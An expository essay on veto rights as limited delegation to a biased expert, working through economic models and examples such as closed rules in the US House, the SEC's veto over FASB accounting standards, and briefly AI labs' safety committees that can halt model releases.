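# Veto rights as a limited form of delegation to an expert

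## What a veto delegates and what it withholds

A veto is the right to reject a proposal but not to replace it with another. A US president can veto a bill, and the shareholders of a US corporation can vote down a merger that its directors want. Economists and political scientists study such rights as a limited form of delegation. They start from a common problem, where someone has to rely on another person who knows more about the matter but wants something a little different. The less informed person could hand over the whole decision, or keep it and ask for advice. Keeping only a veto is a middle option, and much theory since the late 1970s concerns how well it works in this situation.

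Companies that build advanced AI now use vetoes as well. In 2025 OpenAI changed its corporate structure after a review by Delaware's attorney general. Under the resulting terms, which WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces, a Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can require safeguards on a new model, "up to and including halting the release". A safety officer who had only the power to halt releases could stop the company from releasing a model the officer thought dangerous, but could not make it release a shelved model the officer thought safe and useful.

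### The basic model

The theory has two main parties. The principal, whose interests the arrangement should serve, decides how to divide authority. The expert, whom economists usually call the agent, knows more than she does and has different preferences. The theory assumes that no money changes hands over the decision, so she cannot reward him for choosing well or fine him for choosing badly. This assumption rules out the most obvious remedy for a conflict of interest, but it fits legislatures, regulators and most committees well enough.

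*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) uses the standard model. The state of the world, ω, is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the expert sees it. Someone must then choose a decision p, also a number. The principal's ideal decision is ω, and the expert's is ω + b, where b is his bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and that party's ideal, so the principal loses (p − ω)² and the expert loses (p − ω − b)². A miss of 0.2 is therefore four times as bad as a miss of 0.1, and both parties prefer a steady small error to an erratic one with the same average.

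For example, suppose the principal is a legislature, the expert is the head of an agency that runs a public programme, and ω is the budget the programme needs. The agency head always wants 0.1 more than ω. If the legislature ignored him and set the budget itself, its best choice would be 0.5, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Handing over the decision, or asking for advice

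Under full delegation the expert decides and nobody can overrule him. He picks ω + 0.1 in every state, so the principal always loses 0.1², or 0.01. She accepts his bias in return for the use of all his information.

In cheap talk, the expert gives advice that the principal cannot verify, and she then decides as she likes. She keeps control, but the expert knows what she will do with his advice. If she took every report literally, he would add 0.1 to each one, so she cannot take them all literally. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the expert reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in.

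With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two such intervals. The agency head in effect reports "low" when the need is under 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the legislature sets the budget at the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary falls at 0.3 because his ideal budget there is 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he is indifferent between the two reports. The legislature's expected loss is about 0.031, three times what it would lose by letting him decide. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the advice carries no information.

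So in this setting the principal does better to give up control than to give up information. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, attribute the general result for equally likely states to Wouter Dessein: the principal prefers full delegation to any informative cheap talk. With other distributions the answer can change. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that she should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. A principal who already knows roughly what to do gains little from the expert's knowledge, and delegating still exposes her to his bias.

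### Every arrangement is a set of options

Full delegation and cheap talk are two of many possible procedures. The parties might also hold hearings, exchange several rounds of messages or let the expert appeal. The economist Bengt Holmström observed that, without payments, all of these amount to letting the expert choose from a fixed set of decisions, so finding the best procedure means finding the best set.

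The decisions that any procedure produces across all states form a set. Only the expert sees the state, so he can always behave as he would have in another state and obtain any decision in the set. The decision he gets must be one he likes at least as much as any other in the set. The principal could therefore replace the procedure with letting the expert choose from the set, and the outcome would be the same in every state. If the procedure involves chance, the set contains lotteries over decisions. In the budget example, cheap talk amounts to letting the agency head choose from {0.15, 0.65}.

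In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) treat the principal's problem as a choice of set rather than of procedure. She commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the expert picks his favourite from it. Delegation is optimal when she has chosen the set that serves her best.

Optimal delegation needs commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a response that one may later want to change. Suppose the legislature permits any budget up to some limit and the agency head asks for 0.5. The legislature can work out that the need is 0.4, and it would like to grant only that. If he expects this, he will not ask for 0.5, and the parties are back to cheap talk. Kolotilin and colleagues study a principal with partial commitment, who can rule out certain decisions in advance but remains free to choose among the rest. Their example is a university that restricts itself to granting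 tenure or ending the appointment, and so cannot defer the case or raise the salary instead. Because the university has fewer ways to second-guess a department's recommendation, it gets more honest recommendations and does better than under plain cheap talk.

### Why the limit sits on one side

When the expert always wants more than the principal does by a fixed amount, the principal does best to let the expert choose freely up to a cap. In Mylovanov's setting the cap is 1 − b, which is 0.9 in the budget example.

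To derive that number, suppose the legislature sets a cap c. The agency head chooses his ideal budget if it is below c and chooses c otherwise. The cap therefore matters only in states above c − b, where the legislature's ideal budget averages (c − b + 1)/2. The best cap equals that average, which gives c = 1 − b. The legislature thus sets the cap at the budget it would choose if it knew only that the agency head wanted at least that much.

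With a cap of 0.9, the agency head gets his ideal decision whenever the need is below 0.8. When the need is higher, he must settle for 0.9, which is never more than 0.1 from what the legislature wants and is usually closer. The cap therefore leaves the legislature no worse off than full delegation would, whatever the need, and reduces its expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The gain is modest because the bias is small. As the bias b grows, the best cap falls, and once b reaches one half, the legislature does best to fix the decision at 0.5 itself, leaving the agency head no discretion.

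A floor would do harm because it would bind only when the expert's ideal, already above the principal's, fell below the floor, and it would then push the decision further from both. Forbidding a band in the middle would also be a mistake, though less obviously. If the legislature banned budgets between 0.4 and 0.6, an agency head whose ideal fell inside the band would choose the nearer edge. The budget would still be 0.1 too high on average, but the overshoot would range from 0 to 0.2 instead of staying at 0.1, and the legislature's average loss in those states would rise from 0.01 to about 0.013.

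That last argument assumes that all states are equally likely. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example where they are not. Suppose the principal's ideal decision is 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the bias is still 0.1. If she permits only those two decisions, the expert picks the right one each time and she loses nothing. No cap can match this, because a cap high enough to allow 0.9 also lets the expert choose 0.5 when the principal wants 0.4. Alonso and Matouschek show that a single interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. A cap is therefore a good first guess when the bias is constant, but it is not always optimal.

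### Two situations that share a name

A veto also leaves the expert with a set of options, but the set depends on whether he proposes or blocks. People use "veto" for both arrangements, and the difference between them matters more than any procedural detail.

In the uninformed veto, or veto-based delegation, the expert proposes a decision and the principal, who knows less, either accepts it or falls back on the default, meaning whatever happens after a rejection. Mylovanov places this arrangement between cheap talk and full delegation by asking what the principal can substitute for a proposal she dislikes. She can substitute anything under cheap talk, only the default under veto-based delegation, and nothing under full delegation. The expert can therefore obtain either the default or any proposal that the principal would approve after drawing her conclusions from seeing it. She doesn't have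 to list the permitted decisions, because her unwillingness to approve some proposals limits the expert as a cap would. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which the veto is better than delegation however large the conflict, provided that it deters enough bad proposals. Much depends on what the default is and who chose it.

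In the informed veto, someone else makes the proposals and the expert can only block them. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) analyses a proposer who does not know which proposals the veto holder would reject. Such a proposer may benefit from offering several options at once. If the proposer offers only one, the veto holder can choose only between that proposal and the default.

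In the budget example, suppose that a third party proposes 0.6, the default is 0, and the agency head can only accept or reject the proposal. He rejects it when his ideal is nearer to 0 than to 0.6, which happens when the need is below 0.2. The legislature, if it knew the need, would reject it below 0.3. They disagree only when the need is between 0.2 and 0.3, where he accepts a budget that the legislature would have stopped. (An expert with the opposite bias, such as an overcautious safety officer, would block some proposals that deserved to pass.) The legislature's expected loss is about 0.045. It would fall only to about 0.039 if the agency head shared the legislature's aims exactly. Most of the loss therefore comes from having only two options, which even an unbiased veto holder cannot change.

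A safety officer with a veto over model releases can use everything they know to choose between the company's proposal and the default, but has no say in what the company proposes. If releasing a model were strictly a yes-or-no decision, the officer would lack only the power to revive a release that the company had dropped. But a release also has a date, a set of customers and a set of safeguards, and an officer who can only block must accept or refuse the whole package.

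Examples of the uninformed veto include committee bills that the full chamber cannot amend, accounting standards that a government regulator can reject, and loans that a bank's lending staff put to a less informed superior. The presidential veto is the clearest example of an informed veto, since the president knows which bills he would rather block and Congress has to guess. Medical review boards, the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and the safety officials at OpenAI and Anthropic are informed veto holders only to the extent that they know more about the danger than the people who want to go ahead, and a board may depend on those same people for its facts. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and traces real authority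 to who has the information. A safety committee that learns about a model only from the team that built it may have formal authority but little real authority.

Rights to block also differ in what happens when the holder stays silent. Under a halting right, a project goes ahead unless the holder stops it, while under sign-off it waits until the holder approves it. In both cases, the holder chooses between the proposal and the default.

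## Committee bills in Congress: accept or reject, no amendments

A bill in the US House of Representatives usually passes through a standing committee, whose members specialise in one subject, such as farming or taxation. The full chamber, or floor, then considers the bill under rules of debate that the chamber controls. An open rule lets the floor amend the bill in any way. Under a closed rule, the floor must either pass the committee's text unchanged or reject it, and if it rejects the text, existing law stays in force.

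A closed rule is a case of veto-based delegation in which the floor majority is the principal, the committee is both expert and proposer, and existing law is the default. An open rule amounts to cheap talk, because the floor can treat the committee's bill as only advice.

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, describe how the House came to use rules that bar amendments in the late nineteenth century. Speakers decided who could make a motion, and sometimes refused members whose motions they disliked. From 1868 a single motion could bring up a bill and pass it with two thirds of the votes. After 1883 a simple majority could adopt a "special order" from the Rules Committee, and some of these orders barred amendments altogether. Congress was also getting busier, with the number of bills introduced rising from 37,409 between 1871 and 1881 to 81,060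 between 1891 and 1901.

A crowded calendar gives the House a reason to save time, but Gilligan and Krehbiel thought this didn't explain why members give up the right to amend a bill. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, in principle by simple majority, so the members who lose this right could have refused to give it up. Gilligan and Krehbiel asked what a majority gains by restricting itself.

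### How a committee writes a bill that it cannot be sure will pass

The model is the standard one, with a committee in place of the agency head. Suppose the committee is drafting a farm programme's budget. It again wants 0.1 more than the programme needs, and existing law provides 0.4.

Suppose the committee always asks for what it wants, and the floor subtracts 0.1 from each bill to find the need. If the need is 0.8, the committee asks for 0.9, and the floor passes the bill because 0.9 is much closer to 0.8 than the existing 0.4 is. If the need is 0.2, the committee asks for 0.3, and the floor passes that too. The arrangement breaks down when the need is close to what existing law provides. If the need is 0.45, the committee asks for 0.55, but the floor keeps the existing 0.4, which is only 0.05 from the need. The floor would reject every bill between 0.4 and 0.6 for the same reason.

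A committee that foresees this will ask for 0.6 instead of 0.55, because the floor would pass 0.6 if it believed the need was 0.5. But the floor knows that the committee would also be tempted to ask for 0.6 when the need was 0.42 or 0.48. If the committee sent that bill only for needs between 0.4 and 0.5, the average need would be 0.45, and the floor would do better to reject it. The bill can pass only if the committee also sends it for enough needs above 0.5 to raise the average to at least 0.5. Near the default, the committee therefore sends the same bill for a range of needs, and the floor cannot tell them apart.

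In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour, given what the floor infers from each bill. In the one that Gilligan and Krehbiel found, the law stays at 0.4 when the need is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the committee proposes 0.8 when the need is between 0.5 and 0.7. The average need behind a bill of 0.8 is 0.6, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.8, so the floor is just willing to pass it. When the need is below 0.3 or above 0.7, the committee proposes exactly the law it wants, and the floor passes it.

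The floor's expected loss in this equilibrium is about 0.015. With squared losses, the expected loss is the square of the average overshoot plus the variance of the overshoot. The first part comes from the committee's bias and the second from lost information. Here the budget is 0.1 too high on average, which contributes 0.01, and the bills near the default, which don't fully reveal what the committee knows, add another 0.005. The best cheap talk has no overshoot on average but loses so much information that the floor's loss is 0.031. The floor therefore does better to accept the committee's bias in return for most of its knowledge, which is one reason for a majority to adopt a closed rule.

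Gilligan and Krehbiel's other reason is that a closed rule gives the committee more incentive to study the subject. In their model, the committee chooses whether to study, which takes effort, and the floor can see whether it has studied but not what it found. Under an open rule, the committee does all the work, while the floor gets half the benefit and still sets policy, on average, at its own ideal. Under a closed rule, studying also moves policy towards what the committee wants.

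Suppose the bias is still 0.1 and the default is 0.5, the budget the floor would choose with no information. Measured in the same units as the losses, expertise is then worth about 0.053 to the committee under an open rule and 0.088 under a closed rule. If the burden of doing the study is 0.07 in those units, the committee does it only under a closed rule, and the floor's loss falls from 0.083 with no expert to 0.015. Under an open rule the committee often studies less than would be best for the two sides combined. Under a closed rule a strongly biased committee may study more than that, because part of its gain is a loss to the floor.

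The case for a closed rule weakens as the gap between committee and floor grows, because the committee's bias then does the floor more harm. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that a closed rule serves the floor well if the gap is modest. If the gap is larger, the rule is worthwhile only when the committee would not otherwise study the issue, and if it is very large, the floor should keep an open rule however much effort study takes. With the default back at 0.4, these two changes occur at biases of about 0.16 and 0.2. Evidence from the House gives this some support. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012), which uses roll-call votes, found that the further a bill's sponsor stood from an unbiased position, the less likely the House was to handle the bill under a closed rule. This correlation fits the theory but could have other explanations, because party leaders help choose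 the rules and may have motives of their own.

### The dispute over which outcome to expect

Krishna and Morgan (2001) reached a different conclusion from the same model in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*. They found that if all the committee's members share the same bias, the closed rule is better for the floor than the open rule, however large the bias.

Both conclusions follow from the model because the game has more than one equilibrium. In Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, the committee uses an extra bill, 0.6. The law stays at 0.4 when the need is between 0.3 and 0.4, the committee proposes 0.6 when the need is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it proposes 0.8 when the need is between 0.6 and 0.7. The floor is willing to pass 0.6 because the need averages 0.5 when the committee proposes it. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the floor would reject a bill of 0.6, so the committee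 never proposes one. The two equilibria differ in what the floor would infer about the need from that bill.

The extra bill gives the floor a finer picture of the need, and the cost of lost information falls to a quarter of its former size. For a bias of *b*, it is (4/3)*b*³ in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium and (16/3)*b*³ in Gilligan and Krehbiel's. The difference is small for a mildly biased committee. For a strongly biased one it can reverse the ranking of the two rules, as the floor's expected losses show for a default of 0.4:

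| Arrangement | Average overshoot | Loss at bias 0.1 | Loss at bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | none | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Open rule (best cheap talk) | none | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Closed rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | equal to the bias | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Closed rule, Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium | equal to the bias | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| Full delegation | equal to the bias | 0.010 | 0.040 |

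When the committee's bias is 0.2, the floor in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model does barely better under a closed rule than it would by ignoring the committee, and it should prefer an open rule. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the floor should still prefer the closed rule at that bias.

Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium real legislators would reach. Krishna and Morgan's is better for both the committee and the floor because it conveys more information with the same average overshoot, but Gilligan and Krehbiel's requires a simpler pattern of behavior. Krishna and Morgan also found that the open rule is better when committee members have opposed preferences, because it can give the floor all the information without bias, while a closed rule always wastes some of the information. The argument for closed rules therefore depends on the committee leaning one way.

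### Why the right to reject usually costs more than it saves

Gilligan and Krehbiel compared two ways for the floor to keep some control, while Dessein compared the veto with full delegation, in which the principal keeps none. In Congress, full delegation would mean letting the committee's bill become law without a vote. No chamber does this routinely, but a company or a government department can often hand a decision to a specialist outright. Dessein found that the veto is usually worse than full delegation. With a fixed default, this holds even in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, where at a bias of 0.1 the principal's expected loss is 0.0113 under the veto and 0.0100 under full delegation.

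A veto can leave the principal worse off than full delegation, even though she need not use it, because the expert knows that she would use it and changes his proposals to avoid it. Suppose again that existing law provides 0.4. Under full delegation the committee would set the budget at 0.52 when the need is 0.42, and at 0.68 when the need is 0.58. Under the closed rule it proposes 0.6 in both cases, so the floor overpays by 0.18 in the first case and by 0.02 in the second. The average overpayment is still 0.1, but with squared losses, raising the error from 0.1 to 0.18 in one case hurts the floor far more than lowering it from 0.1 to 0.02 in the other helps.

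The same thing happens for all needs from 0.3 to 0.7. The committee overshoots by more than usual in some states and by less in others, and the differences cancel out. The floor's threat to reject therefore doesn't lower the average budget, and it makes the errors less even. A veto leads to both biased decisions and lost information, whereas full delegation leads only to biased decisions and cheap talk only to lost information. Any board that can only approve or reject proposals from better-informed staff, with a fixed fallback, is in the floor's position.

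Dessein's result holds as long as the bias *b* is not too large. In Mylovanov's restatement, if the need is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the default is *d*, full delegation beats the veto whenever *b* is at most (1 − *d*)/3. The committee blurs its bills in a band from *d* − *b* to *d* + 3*b*, and the condition keeps the upper end of that band at or below 1. The limit on the bias is 0.2 when the default is 0.4, and 0.1 when it is 0.7.

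Beyond the limit, the top of the band lies past the end of the scale. With a bias of 0.25 and a default of 0.4, it would reach 1.15, so the part above 1 never occurs. The committee would have overshot by more than 0.25 in that part, so its absence lowers the average overshoot under the veto to about 0.239, slightly below the bias. A principal who cared only about the average error would therefore prefer the veto. With squared losses, she would prefer full delegation (a loss of 0.063 against 0.077), because her errors under the veto are so uneven. Dessein accordingly claims that the veto is better in this range if the principal is not too averse to risk.

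All of this takes the default as given. Mylovanov responds to Dessein that a principal who can choose the default can keep only a veto without losing anything.

### Every equilibrium, and how much depends on the choice

Dessein used Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium because it was the most informative one known, so a more informative one might still have justified the veto. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018), in *Equilibrium informativeness in veto games*, resolved this question by showing how to construct every equilibrium of the game.

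Their method starts from the one need at which the committee's ideal is the default, which is 0.3 in the example. The outcome there must be the default, because the committee can always get it by proposing something the floor is sure to reject. The method then works outwards in both directions, one interval at a time. In each interval, the committee either gets what it wants or sends one bill for all the needs in the interval. A bill above the default must cover enough high needs for the floor to accept it, but it may cover more, so each step allows a range of end points. The veto game therefore has many more equilibria than cheap talk, where fixing the first boundary fixes all the others.

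Lubensky and Schmidbauer then showed that no equilibrium lets the committee reveal the exact need anywhere in the band from *d* − *b* to *d* + 3*b*, provided that the band fits on the scale. At most three bills, including the default, can cover the band. The symmetrical division that Krishna and Morgan had found is the least wasteful. Their equilibrium is therefore the most informative possible under a veto, and Dessein's comparison holds even against it.

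The most informative equilibrium is not always the best for the principal, however. Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe one in which the committee behaves as Krishna and Morgan describe up to a need of 0.8 and proposes 0.9 for every need above that, because the floor rejects anything higher. The veto then comes with the same cap that optimal delegation would impose. At a bias of 0.1, the cap reduces the floor's loss by exactly as much as the blurred bills increase it, so the loss is 0.0100, the same as under full delegation.

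At larger biases, such equilibria can give the floor a lower expected loss than full delegation. Suppose the bias is 0.2, which is still within Dessein's limit, and the floor accepts only 0.7 or anything up to 0.4. The committee proposes its preferred policy for needs up to 0.2, leaves the law unchanged for needs between 0.2 and 0.35, and proposes 0.7 above that. The floor's expected loss is then about 0.034, against 0.040 under full delegation. So Dessein's ranking depends on the parties reaching the most informative equilibrium.

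The floor may be unable to hold to such caps. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the floor infers from a bill for 0.9 that the need is between 0.8 and 1. If the committee unexpectedly asked for 1.0, the floor would reject the bill only if it concluded from the larger request that the need was below 0.7. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium does not require the floor to draw such backward conclusions. A floor that could commit to a cap would avoid this problem, but it would no longer be relying on the veto alone.

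Dessein's ranking depends more on how likely the various needs are than on where the default lies. Suppose the need has a one-half chance of falling between 0.3 and 0.4, with the other half spread evenly over the rest of the scale. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is unchanged, since the committee knows the need and the floor infers the same thing from each bill as before. But half the time the need now falls in the range where the committee settles for existing law, at 0.4, instead of pushing for its own ideal. With a bias of 0.1, the floor's loss falls to about 0.008 under the veto but stays at 0.010 under full delegation, so the floor does better with a veto when existing law is usually about right.

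Lubensky and Schmidbauer use this point to explain why *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reached the opposite conclusion to Dessein. Others had attributed the difference to the paper's low default. But when all needs are equally likely and the bias is 0.1, the veto does slightly worse than delegation even with a default of 0, with a loss of 0.0107 in the most informative equilibrium.

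Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply their model to a doctor who earns more from treating more. The patient may refuse a treatment but cannot prescribe another, so he is in the same position as the floor under a closed rule. A doctor who expects a refusal will overstate a mild illness, which leaves the patient with a less accurate diagnosis as well as too much treatment. The harm from the diagnosis can be the larger of the two, so a study that counts only the extra treatment could miss most of the damage. In their model, insurance helps even a patient who does not mind risk. It lowers what he pays at the time of treatment, which makes him less inclined to refuse and gives the doctor less reason to mislead him.

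The laboratory evidence on closed rules is limited. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2018), participants played a legislature and two informed committee members, one of whom wanted a higher policy than the legislature and the other a lower one. Under the closed rule, the legislature chose between one member's proposal and a fixed status quo, and the other member could only comment. The members passed on useful information, but less of it when their biases were larger. The closed rule was not more informative than the open rule, and at least with modest biases the legislature earned more under the open rule. Having two advisers under the open rule did not help the legislature, because players who received conflicting recommendations tended to ignore both. The experiment did not include a closed rule with a single committee member, the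 case that Gilligan and Krehbiel, Krishna and Morgan, and Dessein disagree about.

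## Accounting standards: choosing what happens after a veto

When the House rejects a bill, whatever law earlier Congresses passed stays in force, so the House inherits its default. A principal who designs a new arrangement can also choose what happens after a veto. Nobody made that choice when the United States set up its present system for writing accounting standards, and the largest dispute in the system's early years shows the problems an inherited default can cause.

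Companies that sell shares to the US public must publish accounts. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, the power to decide how companies prepare them. Since 1938 the SEC has left most of this work to private bodies. The current one, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), was set up in 1973 and has seven full-time members, most of them accountants. A policy statement by the SEC (2003) requires companies to follow the board's standards unless the Commission directs otherwise. The SEC is therefore the principal, and the board is both expert and proposer.

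Mattli and Büthe (2005), in *Global Private Governance*, trace the board's bias to its dependence on the companies that must apply its standards. For thirty years voluntary donations, mostly from business, funded the board, and industry groups wrote 60 to 65 percent of the comments on its drafts. In 1992 the trustees who appoint its members urged the board to drop a proposal that companies count stock options as an expense. Large companies had fought the proposal, and the board dropped it, returning to the idea only after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

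Formally, the SEC has more than a veto, since it may override a standard and write its own. But Mattli and Büthe call the threat of the SEC taking over the work empty. By the mid-1990s the board had about 85 staff, while the office of the SEC's chief accountant had about 25. In 1997 the chief accountant earned $123,000 and a board member $345,000. For most purposes, then, the SEC can accept or refuse a standard but can't easily write a better one.

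### A refusal in 1978

Many of the wells an oil company drills are dry. Under the "successful efforts" method of accounting, the company counts the cost of a dry well as an expense immediately. Under "full cost", it carries that cost forward as part of the cost of the oil it has found elsewhere. A company that drilled ten wells at $10 million each and struck oil in only one would report $90 million of immediate expense under the first method and none under the second. In the 1970s about half the industry used each method.

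A 1975 energy law required the SEC to settle how oil and gas producers should keep their accounts, so that the government could build a reliable energy database, and allowed it to rely on the FASB. According to the Department of Justice (1978), the SEC proposed adopting the board's draft in September 1977, and the department asked it to wait until it had studied the effect on competition. In December the board issued Statement 19, which required all producers to use successful efforts. According to the SEC Historical Society, small producers, who mostly used full cost, feared that the change would make their reported earnings lower and more erratic, and so make it harder to raise money. They won support in Congress and among federal agencies. But *Oil and Gas Accounting Standards* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's own auditors, called for a uniform standard because investors and policymakers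 needed comparable figures.

At the end of August 1978 the SEC refused to impose Statement 19. Its *Decision on Financial Accounting and Reporting Requirements for Oil and Gas Producers* (1978) concluded that neither method gave investors enough information, and let companies go on using either one, with additional disclosures. The SEC also announced that it would try to develop a third method, which would value a company's proven reserves. Its chairman conceded that this might not be feasible, because estimates of reserves are so imprecise. The board suspended Statement 19 the following February. In 1982 it developed new disclosure requirements, which the SEC accepted, but companies could still use either of the old methods.

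The SEC's refusal therefore left the industry with the same mixture of methods that had prompted the demand for a uniform standard. The SEC may have been right that Statement 19 was a poor choice, but its attempt to put something else in place achieved little, as one would expect given its shortage of staff.

Members of Congress had complained that the SEC gave the Financial Accounting Standards Board too much power. *The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Financial Accounting Standards Board* (Melumad and Shibano, 1994) examined that complaint with a formal model and concluded that the SEC may have delegated too little, because keeping a full veto could make standard-setting less effective. Dessein's later comparison, in which an expert distorts his proposals to get them past a veto, supports this conclusion. But Mylovanov notes that Melumad and Shibano also showed that a form of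 veto can achieve some of the best outcomes available to the principal. Mylovanov then studied when this is possible in general.

### A default that works as a cap

If the principal keeps a veto and can also choose the default, she can achieve the same outcome as under optimal delegation. Mylovanov named this result the veto-power principle in the version of the work published in 2008.

In the budget example, with a bias b of 0.1, the legislature does best to let the agency head choose any budget up to 1 − b, or 0.9. Suppose the legislature keeps a veto instead of writing this cap into law, and announces that the budget will be 0.9 if it rejects a request.

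When the need is below 1 − 2b, or 0.8, the agency head asks for exactly what he wants. If he requests 0.5, the legislature infers that the need is 0.4. It would prefer 0.4 but can choose only between 0.5 and the default of 0.9, so it approves 0.5. It approves every request below 0.9 for the same reason, since the request is only 0.1 above the need and the default is further above it.

When the need is above 0.8, the agency head wants more than 0.9. Suppose he asks for 1.0. He would prefer 1.0 to 0.9 only if the need were above 0.85, so the legislature can infer that the need averages about 0.925. That is closer to 0.9 than to 1.0, so the legislature rejects the request. It would reject any other request above 0.9 by the same calculation, so he settles for 0.9.

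The legislature commits only to the default budget. It never has to punish anyone or respond to a request in a way it would not want to at the time. When needs are low, the default of 0.9 would be so wasteful that the legislature accepts a request that is slightly too high, which lets the agency head reveal what he knows. When needs are high, the default is close to what the legislature wants, so it is willing to refuse any larger request.

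The legislature's expected loss has two parts. For needs up to 1 − 2b the budget is too high by b, which contributes b² × (1 − 2b). For the remaining needs the budget is 1 − b and the error runs evenly from b too high to b too low, which contributes 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of 0.1 this comes to 0.00867, the same as with a written cap. The advantage over full delegation grows with the bias:

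| Bias | Best default | Expected loss with that default | Expected loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

At a bias of 0.3, the legislature does worse with full delegation than it would by ignoring the agency head and setting the budget at 0.5, which loses 0.083. The veto with a well-chosen default is still much better than either.

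In the model, a low default makes the legislature more willing to approve excessive requests, because the default is so inadequate when the need is high. The recipe therefore runs against the usual instinct to discipline an overspending agency by threatening it with very little money. Mylovanov cites a US homeland security appropriation in which Congress granted $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors but withheld $160 million until its committees approved a spending plan. If the committees refused, the agency would have $180 million. Congress may have had good reasons for a low figure, such as making sure that a plan arrived at all.

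In this equilibrium the agency head never submits a request that the legislature would refuse, so an outsider would never see a veto. The SEC described its refusals of the board's standards as rare. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Private Ordering* that the SEC exercises little control over the board and uses its veto infrequently. Rare vetoes alone can't show whether the SEC has control, because a veto would go unused both if it worked perfectly and if nobody feared it. Schwarcz also cites the rule that let Enron keep the debts of special entities off its balance sheet and the board's slowness on issues that investors care about. He proposes that the SEC should have to endorse each standard before it takes effect. This would make the SEC examine each standard, but it would not change what happens when the SEC refuses one.

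### Why a milder default fails

Suppose the legislature thinks a default of 0.9 is too generous and sets it at 0.8. If the agency head still asked for exactly what he wanted, a request for 0.85 would reveal a need of 0.75, and the legislature would prefer 0.8. It would reject every such request between 0.8 and 1.0, so he would have to make his requests less precise, as with the committee bills near existing law. In one equilibrium, he accepts 0.8 when the need is between 0.7 and 0.8 and asks for 1.0 when it is higher. The legislature's expected loss is then 0.0100, the same as under full delegation.

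The legislature could reduce the loss to about 0.0087, almost the optimum, by refusing to go above about 0.89. But it would then have to turn down an unexpected request for 1.0. The agency head would prefer 1.0 to 0.89 only when the need was above about 0.85, so the need would average about 0.92, and the legislature would rather grant 1.0 than fall back on the default of 0.8. With the default at 0.9, it would have no reason to grant such a request.

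Setting the default too high does less harm. At a default of 1.0, the agency head gets his ideal whenever the need is below 0.9, and the legislature loses 0.0093, still less than under full delegation. Mylovanov shows that a veto beats full delegation for any default above 1 − b on the scale, however risk-averse the principal is. The veto stops mattering only when the default reaches 1.1, the most the agency head would ever want. Dessein's finding that full delegation beats a veto is compatible with the veto-power principle, because it concerned defaults well below this range (at most 0.7 when the bias is 0.1).

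The best default is 1 − b, so it moves towards the end of the scale as the bias shrinks. It should be 0.7 for an expert whose bias is 0.3, and 0.99 for one whose bias is 0.01. A principal who nearly agrees with her expert gains little from restraining him, so she wants a cap that seldom binds and a default that she would almost never prefer to his proposals. If she chose 0.7 for the expert with a bias of 0.01, she would be tempted to overrule him whenever the need was close to 0.7, although his requests there would be almost exactly right.

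### Giving up the power to correct

A legislature with a well-chosen default might still want a few options besides that default. Mylovanov examined this by extending the plain veto, which allows only the default, so that the principal can replace a proposal with any decision from a list she fixes beforehand.

Suppose the legislature may replace a request with either 0.9 or 0.5. If the agency head asks for 0.55, he reveals a need of 0.45, and the legislature will give him 0.5. It will do the same with any honest request between 0.5 and 0.7. These corrections would bring the budget closer to the need if he kept asking honestly. Instead, he'll ask for more or send the same request for many different needs, and both sides will be worse off on average. Mylovanov proved that the principal can reach the optimal outcome only if her list of replacements includes the highest decision she wants the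 expert to be able to take and none of the others she wants to allow. Entries above that cap do no harm, because she would never use them.

The SEC can legally write any standard it likes, so it is formally in the position of a principal under cheap talk, who can second-guess everything. But its lack of staff makes that power hard to use. Mattli and Büthe treat this imbalance as a weakness in public oversight, and it is one if the board's bias is large. If the bias is small, the imbalance may encourage the board to propose what it thinks best instead of guessing how the SEC would rewrite it. The SEC did use its power in 1978, when it responded to Statement 19 by announcing a method of its own.

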